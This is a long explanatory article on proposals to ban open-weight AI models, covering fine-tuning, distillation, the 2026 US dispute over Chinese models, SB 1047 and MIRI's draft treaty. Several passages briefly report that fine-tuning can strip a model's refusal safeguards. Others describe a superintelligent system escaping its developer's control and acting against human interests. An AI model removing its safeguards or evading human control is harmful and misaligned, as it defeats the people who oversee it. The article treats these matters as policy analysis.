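# Proposals to ban open-weight AI models because of superintelligence risk, and the case against them

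## What open-weight models are and why their release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, change how it behaves and share the result, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The best-known AI products, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use closed models, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send requests to those servers without receiving the weights.

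Some people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, want governments to ban publishing the weights of at least the most capable models. Others want to halt the training of such models, which would also end their open release. Opponents reply that a ban would sacrifice too much, that governments could not enforce it, or that it would make the world less safe.

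### Weights, and what a copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its own stored numbers through many layers, and predicts what text should come next. The stored numbers are the weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". They start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the predictions are good. Most of what the developer paid for is in the weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 governments and international organisations advised on. A person who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending and pays only for the bandwidth.

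Running a model can be harder than downloading it. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights) and gives the few lines of code that start it. The parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. No home computer can work with that much data, so the user needs a rack of specialised chips or a rented equivalent in the cloud. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about a hundredth as many parameters, needs some 14 gigabytes at half a byte each, and fits on one good graphics card. Anyone can download either model and run it without permission, but the cost of hardware limits who can run the largest models.

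Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples at far lower cost than training a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, but fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that the holder can combine the model with others, compress it so that it costs less to run, build it into an agent (a program that lets a model use tools and act over many steps) and redistribute the results, all without the developer's help or knowledge.

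People do this on a large scale. In August 2026 Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that the count had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba can't have examined more than a small fraction of them.

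Distillation is another way to copy a model's abilities, and it does not require the weights. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which cheaply reproduces much of the other model's ability. Closed models can be distilled too, since their customers see the outputs, though the hosting company can try to detect this and close the account. Distillation can therefore transfer ability from a closed model to an open one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to distill their models.

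### Open weights, open source and closed models

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. In software, open source means that the public gets a program's human-readable code under a licence that lets people use and change it freely. For AI, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to make freely available the model's weights, all necessary code, including the training code, and information about the training data. With the weights alone, an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it or find out fully what went into it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires.

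Licences also often fail to prevent misuse. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. Terms like these may restrain a firm with a legal department and a reputation, but they do much less to stop someone who means harm. Özcan and colleagues point to the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

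Physical access to the weights therefore matters more for a ban than the licence or the missing data. The ban's wording also matters. If a statute prohibited "open source AI" and a court applied the Open Source Initiative's definition, the statute would cover none of Mozilla's sixteen releases.

Closed models also vary in how much they let outsiders do. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models people can reach only through an app, models other programs can call through an interface (an API), and models customers can fine-tune through an API. Even when customers fine-tune a model, the altered weights stay on the provider's servers. Users can still sometimes remove safeguards, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did so through a closed model's fine-tuning interface. But a provider can detect such an attempt and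 cut the customer off.

### The controls a developer loses

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power to step in after release. The table draws on Toh and Jain's list of the controls a developer has when it hosts a model, and on Bengio and colleagues' account of what happens to published copies.

| Control | Developer hosts the model | Developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
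| Monitor use | Can log requests, detect unusual activity and investigate abuse | Sees nothing of copies that run on other people's machines |
| Limit use | Can cap the number of requests and filter what goes in and out | The person running the copy decides whether any limits apply |
| Withdraw access | Can suspend a user or a whole class of users | Has no account to suspend |
| Update safeguards | Can give every user a fix at once | Can offer a corrected version, which users may ignore |
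| Shut the model down | Can stop the service for everyone | Can stop only its own service; the copies go on working |

A developer that publishes weights and also sells hosted access keeps the controls in the middle column only on its own servers. For example, according to Metro Libre, Moonshot opened its hosted service for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face twelve days later. If someone had found a dangerous ability in the model during those twelve days, Moonshot could have switched the model off. Since the weights were released, it has been able to do little more than warn people.

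Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers, who may not know where else to look. Deletion does not stop a determined person once others have saved the files or posted them elsewhere. Products built on the model also inherit its flaws, and no central operator can correct them all.

A company can publish a closed model later, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published. This is a good reason for caution when nobody is sure what a model can do, but it doesn't settle much on its own, for at least three reasons. First, irreversibility matters only to the extent that the model is dangerous. Second, thieves or insiders may take the weights of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the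 most capable attackers. Third, users often want this permanence. A hospital or bank that runs its own copy keeps its data on site, and no supplier can withdraw or change the model. Amazon (2026) gave customers' wish for control as a reason for publishing the weights of its Ergo model.

### Who publishes the strongest models

As of early December 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other companies include Z.ai with GLM 5.3, DeepSeek with V4.1 Flash, Alibaba with Qwen3.8, and MiniMax. Outside China, Mistral of France has Mistral Large 4, Meta has Muse Spark Open and Nvidia has Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, its first open weights since 2019, date from August 2025 and are old by the field's standards. The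 newest large release is Ergo, which the American company Amazon published on 1 December under a free licence that Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) describes as subject to an acceptable use policy. Amazon compared eight open-weight models, largely in tests it ran itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on eight of the nine public benchmarks, and Ergo led on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's private tests. The comparison omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it is not a complete ranking. Chinese developers do not release the weights of all their models. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max, launched in November, only through an interface. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, by months on most recent estimates.

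### How laws single out the most capable models

Few people want to ban all of these models, small ones included, so a law needs some way of picking out the dangerous ones. The usual yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

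A token is a word or a piece of one. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion per token, so a model of its design would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

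Compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a crude measure of danger. Toh and Jain observe that its relation to capability shifts as training methods become more efficient. Distillation weakens that relation further, since it can make a model more capable than its own training compute would suggest. A threshold that covers the right models this year may miss equally capable ones a few years later.

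### Two different fears

The case for a ban rests on two fears that people often confuse. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under malicious use risks and loss of control under malfunction risks.

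Publishing a model's weights contributes to each danger differently. The risk of misuse depends on who has a copy. A company that hosts a model can refuse would-be attackers, watch for them and cut off their access, but an attacker with a copy of a published model can remove its safeguards and use it. Misuse is a danger even without superintelligence, because a far less capable model could still help with an attack.

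A superintelligent system that escaped its developer's control would be dangerous even if no attacker were involved and the developer had never published its weights. Publishing them could increase the danger, because no single operator could then switch the model off everywhere, and more people could modify it carelessly or let it act unsupervised. Keeping the model behind a well-guarded interface might satisfy someone who fears only misuse, but someone who fears loss of control may object to building it at all.

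Nobody has yet published the weights of a superintelligent model, so a ban on these grounds would be a precaution against something that does not exist, and it would burden developers and users of existing models. Does the risk from superintelligence justify forbidding the publication of weights? If so, should the ban cover only future superintelligent models, the largest of today's models, or any model from which someone might build a superintelligent one?

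## What would count as a ban, and the 2026 dispute over Chinese models

People who argue about banning open-weight models often have different rules in mind. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but also asks for a ban on those that fail safety tests. The two positions are consistent because he opposes only a ban on the whole category. The word "ban" was similarly ambiguous in the US dispute over Chinese open-weight models that began in July 2026, in which superintelligence played almost no part.

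### Five forms of ban

At least five kinds of rule could stop people from publishing or using open-weight models.

| Form | What it forbids | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Publishing the weights of some class of models | Developers, and perhaps anyone who reposts the files |
| Duties a publisher cannot meet | Nothing outright, but it requires a developer to be able to recall a model, monitor its use continuously or shut it down | Developers, whether or not they publish weights |
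| Training ban | Training models above some limit, whether or not anyone would publish the weights | Developers, and perhaps the data centres they rent |
| Use ban | Hosting or using certain models whose weights are already public | Hosting sites, cloud companies, businesses, public agencies and sometimes individuals |
| Ban by country of origin | Importing, buying or using models developed in a named country | Importers, buyers and users in the country that passes the law |

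These forms can overlap. A ban by country of origin often works by forbidding use, but it selects models by who made them, while the other forms usually select them by capability, training compute or test results. A lawmaker worried about dangerous models and a lawmaker worried about Chinese models would therefore draw up different lists of models to ban.

### One start-up under each rule

Suppose a US start-up has downloaded a Chinese model, fine-tuned it on its own data, and runs it on its own servers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, did much the same when it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

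A release ban would not affect this start-up, which already has the weights and isn't publishing any. American law could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing them in Beijing. The ban could apply only if the start-up shared its own version, and that would depend on whether the statute defined a fine-tuned copy as a new model and whether it defined reposting public files as publishing.

Duties that a publisher cannot meet amount to a release ban for a developer that publishes weights, even if they look milder, because publishing gives up the controls they require. The start-up can log every request on its own servers and switch off its own copy, so it could comply even though Moonshot could not. Whether it may keep using the model depends on whether the law also holds users responsible for the original developer's failure to comply.

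A duty of this kind has already taken closed models off the market without a ban. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before it gave any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and so disabled the models for everyone. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have disabled the models for everyone, and so could not have complied.

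How a training ban would affect the start-up depends on how the law counts training. Its own fine-tuning would fall below almost any limit. But a law could add the original developer's training to the total, since otherwise companies could reach a forbidden model in small steps. Any fine-tuned version of a model above the limit would then also be above it. A training ban would not take away the copy the start-up already runs, although it might prevent the next one. It would also apply to closed developers such as OpenAI, which could still train any model they like under a release ban.

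A ban on use could shut down the start-up's product, though a narrow one might not cover it. MacCarthy would enforce his ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A start-up with a saved copy of the model and its own hardware doesn't need these companies, so the law would have to forbid use as well as hosting. It would also have to define how much fine-tuning makes a banned model a different one.

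That last problem is hardest for a ban by country of origin, because a model can be partly Chinese and partly American. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how such a ban would treat an American company running the software on local servers, a Chinese model that a US start-up has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Lawmakers have had a text they could test against these questions since January 2025.

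### Senator Hawley's import ban

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China. The bill's definition covers anything that could contribute to AI capabilities, including chips and servers, so it does not distinguish between open and closed models or between a frontier system and a small translation program.

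TechInformed (2025) read the bill as forbidding Americans to download models such as DeepSeek R1, which is the natural reading, although the bill never defines importation. The bill doesn't prohibit possession or use, so a start-up that downloaded the weights before the deadline could apparently keep running them, while one that downloaded them afterwards would break the law. It also doesn't specify whether a Chinese model fine-tuned in America still counts as developed in China.

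A person who wilfully imported the technology would face the criminal penalties of US export-control law, which TechInformed put at up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual. TechInformed also mentioned fines of $100 million for companies, but the bill sets that fine for violating a separate prohibition on doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions.

The bill did not become law. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Senator Hawley's office justified it on the grounds of American economic superiority and the need to stop subsidising the Chinese Communist Party's innovation. The office also described DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent American technology shares plummeting.

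Officials in the Trump administration then tried other measures against Chinese AI during 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to trade in controlled goods. It also circulated draft rules under its powers over supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory against Chinese AI developers. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Few could have met that duty, since hardly any company can guarantee the security of any software. Colleagues who wanted to keep the industry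 free of regulation blocked all four plans.

### Kimi K3 and the July reports

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. The model came close to the best American models on many benchmarks at a fraction of the price. On 20 July, Axios reported that officials were reviving efforts to impose what its sources called de facto bans. By then, some of the people who had blocked the earlier attempts, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and advocates of a harder line on China had become more vocal.

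The Axios report is weaker evidence of a coming ban than its opening suggests. Two of its sources did not expect an outright prohibition. One expected something "slower and more durable": procurement rules, threats of being put on the Entity List, and public pressure on American users. The other described a campaign to draw attention to possible backdoors in Chinese models.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a later, fuller account from the *New York Times*. For weeks, three senior officials had debated how far to intervene: Scott Bessent, who runs the Treasury, Howard Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Five people told the newspaper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing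 business with them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites another *Times* report that the White House was leaning towards bans on particular models.

Most of these measures would have affected our start-up less directly than Hawley's import ban. A ban aimed at cloud companies does not apply to a company with its own servers. Entity listing may also do little to restrict published weights. Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its models.

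A second issue entered the dispute on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Kratsios had made a similar complaint about foreign companies in an April memo, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). After Kimi K3, he was careful to separate the two issues. The administration objected to large-scale covert distillation but not to ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

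### Who signed the letters

American users of Chinese models were the first to organise. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote to President Trump. In the passages reproduced by the Atlantic Council, they argued that cutting them off from models available abroad would entrench incumbents and act as "a tax on intelligence" while foreign competitors kept using the full range.

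The large companies followed on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic never signed.

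The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it rejects prohibition as the response. It argues that open weights widen access and competition, give customers control over their data, and help defenders find flaws. It also asks policymakers not to confuse distillation, which it calls a widely used technique, with misappropriation. The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models prompted it. It therefore commits its signatories to opposing the prohibition of open weights in general, but not to any position on whether the government should treat Moonshot differently from Meta.

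Many signatories had money at stake. Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Nvidia gains from any model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. The August list includes the food-delivery company DoorDash, whose use of Chinese models two House committees were investigating at the time. The signatories' arguments may still be right, but signatures from companies that would lose money under a ban are poor evidence that a ban would harm the public.

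A different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the fear of superintelligence. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies published it on 28 July. According to Willison, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The employees were concerned about the speed of that development, in closed companies as much as in open ones.

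### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

Several news organisations, all relying at least partly on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against Chinese open-weight models, but the reports differ on what the companies asked for. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that they were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that the companies wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta too, and that they were raising alarms about Chinese open models. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that they were pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Only one source, in the Axios report of 20 July, said that the leading companies or their allies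 brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every few months.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. A spokesperson added that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness and called for a national framework to evaluate new models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, was unpersuaded and accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

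Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on behalf of the company. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called such models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He feared that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He also feared that people might misuse powerful models, or that the models might have serious alignment problems (goals or behaviour that their makers did not intend). He thought a ban on use by American businesses would address neither fear, because an authoritarian government could train its best model in secret and cybercriminals are rarely legitimate US businesses. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim.

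Amodei's denial and the lobbying reports can both be true, because a company can press for sanctions on Moonshot, tighter chip controls and action against distillation without seeking a ban on open weights. The published evidence for Sacks's accusation is much weaker than the evidence that the two companies wanted the government to curb their Chinese rivals.

Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models "as a category", but in the same statement he asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. He doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If its developer may not publish it, that is a release ban in the sense used here, though most people would find it easier to defend than a ban on the whole category.

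### The White House exemption

By early August the administration had backed away from hard measures, at least for the time being. On 4 August, following an executive order in early June, officials previewed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only the most advanced closed-source models that could threaten national security. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the same exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

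The exemption also covered Chinese open-weight models, because under the definition a model with published weights is not closed-source, wherever its developer is based. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* relayed a Bloomberg report that the White House had explicitly told the American companies that these models would not be subject to the tests. MacCarthy was less certain, writing only that the exemption "would seem to" include them, and other coverage made the question seem open.

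The confusion arose because officials were still considering other action against Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was a way to cooperate with developers before release, and that limits on using Chinese models were a separate fight over access and procurement. Chinese open-weight models are thus exempt from the testing framework, but it does not protect them from sanctions, blacklists or purchasing rules. According to Axios, the framework's text also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

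The White House has not published the framework, so every account of it depends on people who saw it or heard officials describe it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the same meeting told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models. The exemption is the policy as of August 2026, and later versions may not include it.

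### Disclosure, and the House report

After the summer the pressure shifted to American users of Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An order barring DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies became public in October. In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed a plan to make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Straits Times carried the story as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which mentioned Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had gained any support. A duty to disclose is meant to make using Chinese models embarrassing,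 but it is not one of the five bans, since a company could post a notice and keep using the models.

On 20 November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both Republicans, published the results of a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, that companies chose them for cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competed at the same price. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare article on the findings, reported that 60 per cent of American demand in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren also reported that American models could cost up to 30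 times as much per token.

The chairmen made twelve recommendations. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to prohibit Chinese-developed models in federal information systems and in work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and forbid the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists other proposals, including an AI bill of materials, which records the components inside a product, and a national initiative to build American open-weight models. That initiative would include lawful access to the best American models for training, much as Hedlin had suggested.

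These recommendations would ban models by country of origin, but only for certain buyers and uses. The start-up could keep serving restaurants or law firms, but it would have to replace its model to get a federal contract or to supply a sensitive function at a power company. The recommendations have no legal force of their own, but companies may act before a law requires it. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Axios's source had predicted in July that such pressure would last longer than a ban.

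The chairmen mentioned "Super Intelligence" only as something America is "investing billions and racing to build" while Beijing closes the gap with stolen technology.

### Which motives survive without superintelligence

The dispute involved four motives: rivalry with China, protection of intellectual property, commercial advantage and fear of misuse. People often shifted between these motives, which would justify very different rules. All four would remain even if superintelligence were impossible.

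Rivalry with China gives a reason to keep Chinese models out of government and critical infrastructure. The House chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is apt in that a fine-tuned and renamed model is even harder to trace than a radio mast. It is weaker on dependence, because a company that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever Beijing does next, though it may come to depend on the supply of new versions. The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, a finding Uren calls "a bit handwavy" because the same could be true of any AI system. Above all, rivalry is no reason to forbid American open-weight models, and the chairmen responded to it by asking for more of them.

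The intellectual property complaint supports action against companies that copied, whether or not they published the result, but not against developers that trained their models honestly. If Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to distill Fable, the offence would be the same if it had kept Kimi K3 closed. The facts were in dispute in July, when Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. The House chairmen have since written that federal investigations found major Chinese developers harvesting outputs from American models through proxy networks. Even if that is right, it justifies sanctions on those developers and perhaps, as a penalty, a ban on using particular models.

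Commercial advantage explains much of the lobbying on both sides, but it is a weak reason for or against a ban. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute to the *Times* as a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. A ban would help companies that sell closed models and raise costs for their customers. The strongest public argument for a ban on commercial grounds is that Chinese developers sustain losses with state support to drive out competitors. Governments usually respond to subsidised imports with tariffs, but a tariff on a free download would raise no money.

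Only the fear of misuse supports a release ban that ignores nationality, because an attacker can use an American model as easily as a Chinese one. The measures under discussion in July were not well suited to preventing misuse, since a criminal could still have used Kimi K3 even if Airbnb could not. The evidence of danger was also mixed at that point. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American government test in which Kimi K3 failed on all 41 tasks to gain full control of the target program, while the best closed models averaged about twenty successes. By September, according to the House chairmen, an American AI developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is a closed model that its makers had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The unnamed developer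 may well compete with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model to date for cyber operations.

None of the four motives gives much reason for a training ban on American closed developers. Rivalry with China and commercial advantage count against such a ban, which would hold back the companies the other measures are supposed to help. People who want to stop those companies too have to base their case on what the models might do.

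## Proposals made on grounds of superintelligence risk

Several organisations have proposed restrictions on grounds of superintelligence risk since 2023, long before Kimi K3 alarmed policymakers in Washington. Their proposals would apply to every developer above some threshold, whether American or Chinese, open or closed. The early proposals set the threshold so low that they would have barred companies from publishing models that thousands of people were already running. The newer ones are mainly about training and contain little about open weights.

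### The thresholds of 2023 and early 2024

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, replied with draft rules for what it called powerful AI systems. A model would have counted as powerful if it met any of three tests: it took about 10²³ FLOP to train, it had about 80 billion parameters, or it scored above 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The compute threshold is roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020. The Center wanted regulators to update this threshold as algorithms improved, which in practice would have meant lowering it.

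The rules would in effect have ruled out publishing the weights of powerful systems, through the requirements they attached to those systems rather than an explicit ban. They therefore belong with the proposals that impose duties a publisher cannot meet. The Center assured the NTIA that the rules would regulate only a small fraction of AI development, which was probably true by number of projects. But that fraction included Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023 and which soon became the basis for thousands of fine-tuned versions.

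The Future Society, a think tank that advises policymakers in Europe and America, proposed something similar in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*. Its middle tier covered models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or with MMLU scores between 68 and 88 per cent. Providers would have had to monitor each of these models continuously and be able to retract it after deployment, which a publisher of weights cannot do. The think tank almost certainly knew this, because the same document condemned Meta's release of the Llama weights as an egregious case of misuse.

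The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, first proposed rules that would have put Llama 2 under a new federal agency. By early 2024 it said it wanted more targeted rules, and it had raised its threshold for "high risk" models to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85 per cent on MMLU. The group confirmed in an interview that developers would not be allowed to open-source a model above that threshold. GPT-4, the leading closed model at the time, already scored above 85 per cent. The rule would therefore have kept open-weight models just below GPT-4's level for as long as it was in force, however much closed models improved.

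Others went further. PauseAI, a protest movement, suggested requiring developers to get approval for training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, which OpenAI's GPT-2 had passed in 2019. StopAI, a campaign, wanted to eliminate all AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, open or closed. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs an organisation that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, called on the government to stop Meta from releasing Llama 2 at all.

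None of these proposals became law, but in early 2024 at least three organisations had published thresholds that existing open-weight models exceeded. Supporters of AI safety who offer the reassurance that nobody has ever tried to ban the open models people actually use, as some do at times, are therefore wrong.

### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

California came closer to passing a law that affected open weights. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was a thousand times higher than the Center for AI Safety's, and no open-weight model of the time came near it. Later amendments limited the bill further to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

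As first written, the bill required the developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down fully, including all copies and derivatives on anyone's computers. A developer that published a covered model's weights, such as Meta with a future Llama, could not have shut down the copies other people held. It would have been in breach from the first download, although the bill never mentioned a ban on publishing.

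Wiener then narrowed the definition of a full shutdown. In the final version, it meant ending the model's training and shutting down the copies and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. A company that had published its weights would have had to switch off only its own servers.

Open-source groups still objected to the bill's requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that neither their model nor the derivatives others made from it would cause or enable a critical harm. Mozilla (2024), the AI research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August 2024 that developers could not responsibly certify this. They compared it to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would type a ransom note with it. They also wanted clearer limits on the state's power to decide, from 2027, which models the law covered. The legislature passed the bill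 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

The amendment had removed the part of the bill that was impossible to comply with. The remaining risk of liability could have deterred a cautious company from publishing a very large model, but would not have made publishing one illegal.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed current proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead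 a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues chose a treaty over a national law because they think an American pause alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for that before it exists. The agreement therefore limits the inputs to training, and it presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The limits on training work as follows:

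- Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present at the site, must approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, unless the coalition grants an exception for something like medicine or self-driving cars.
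- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that already exists.

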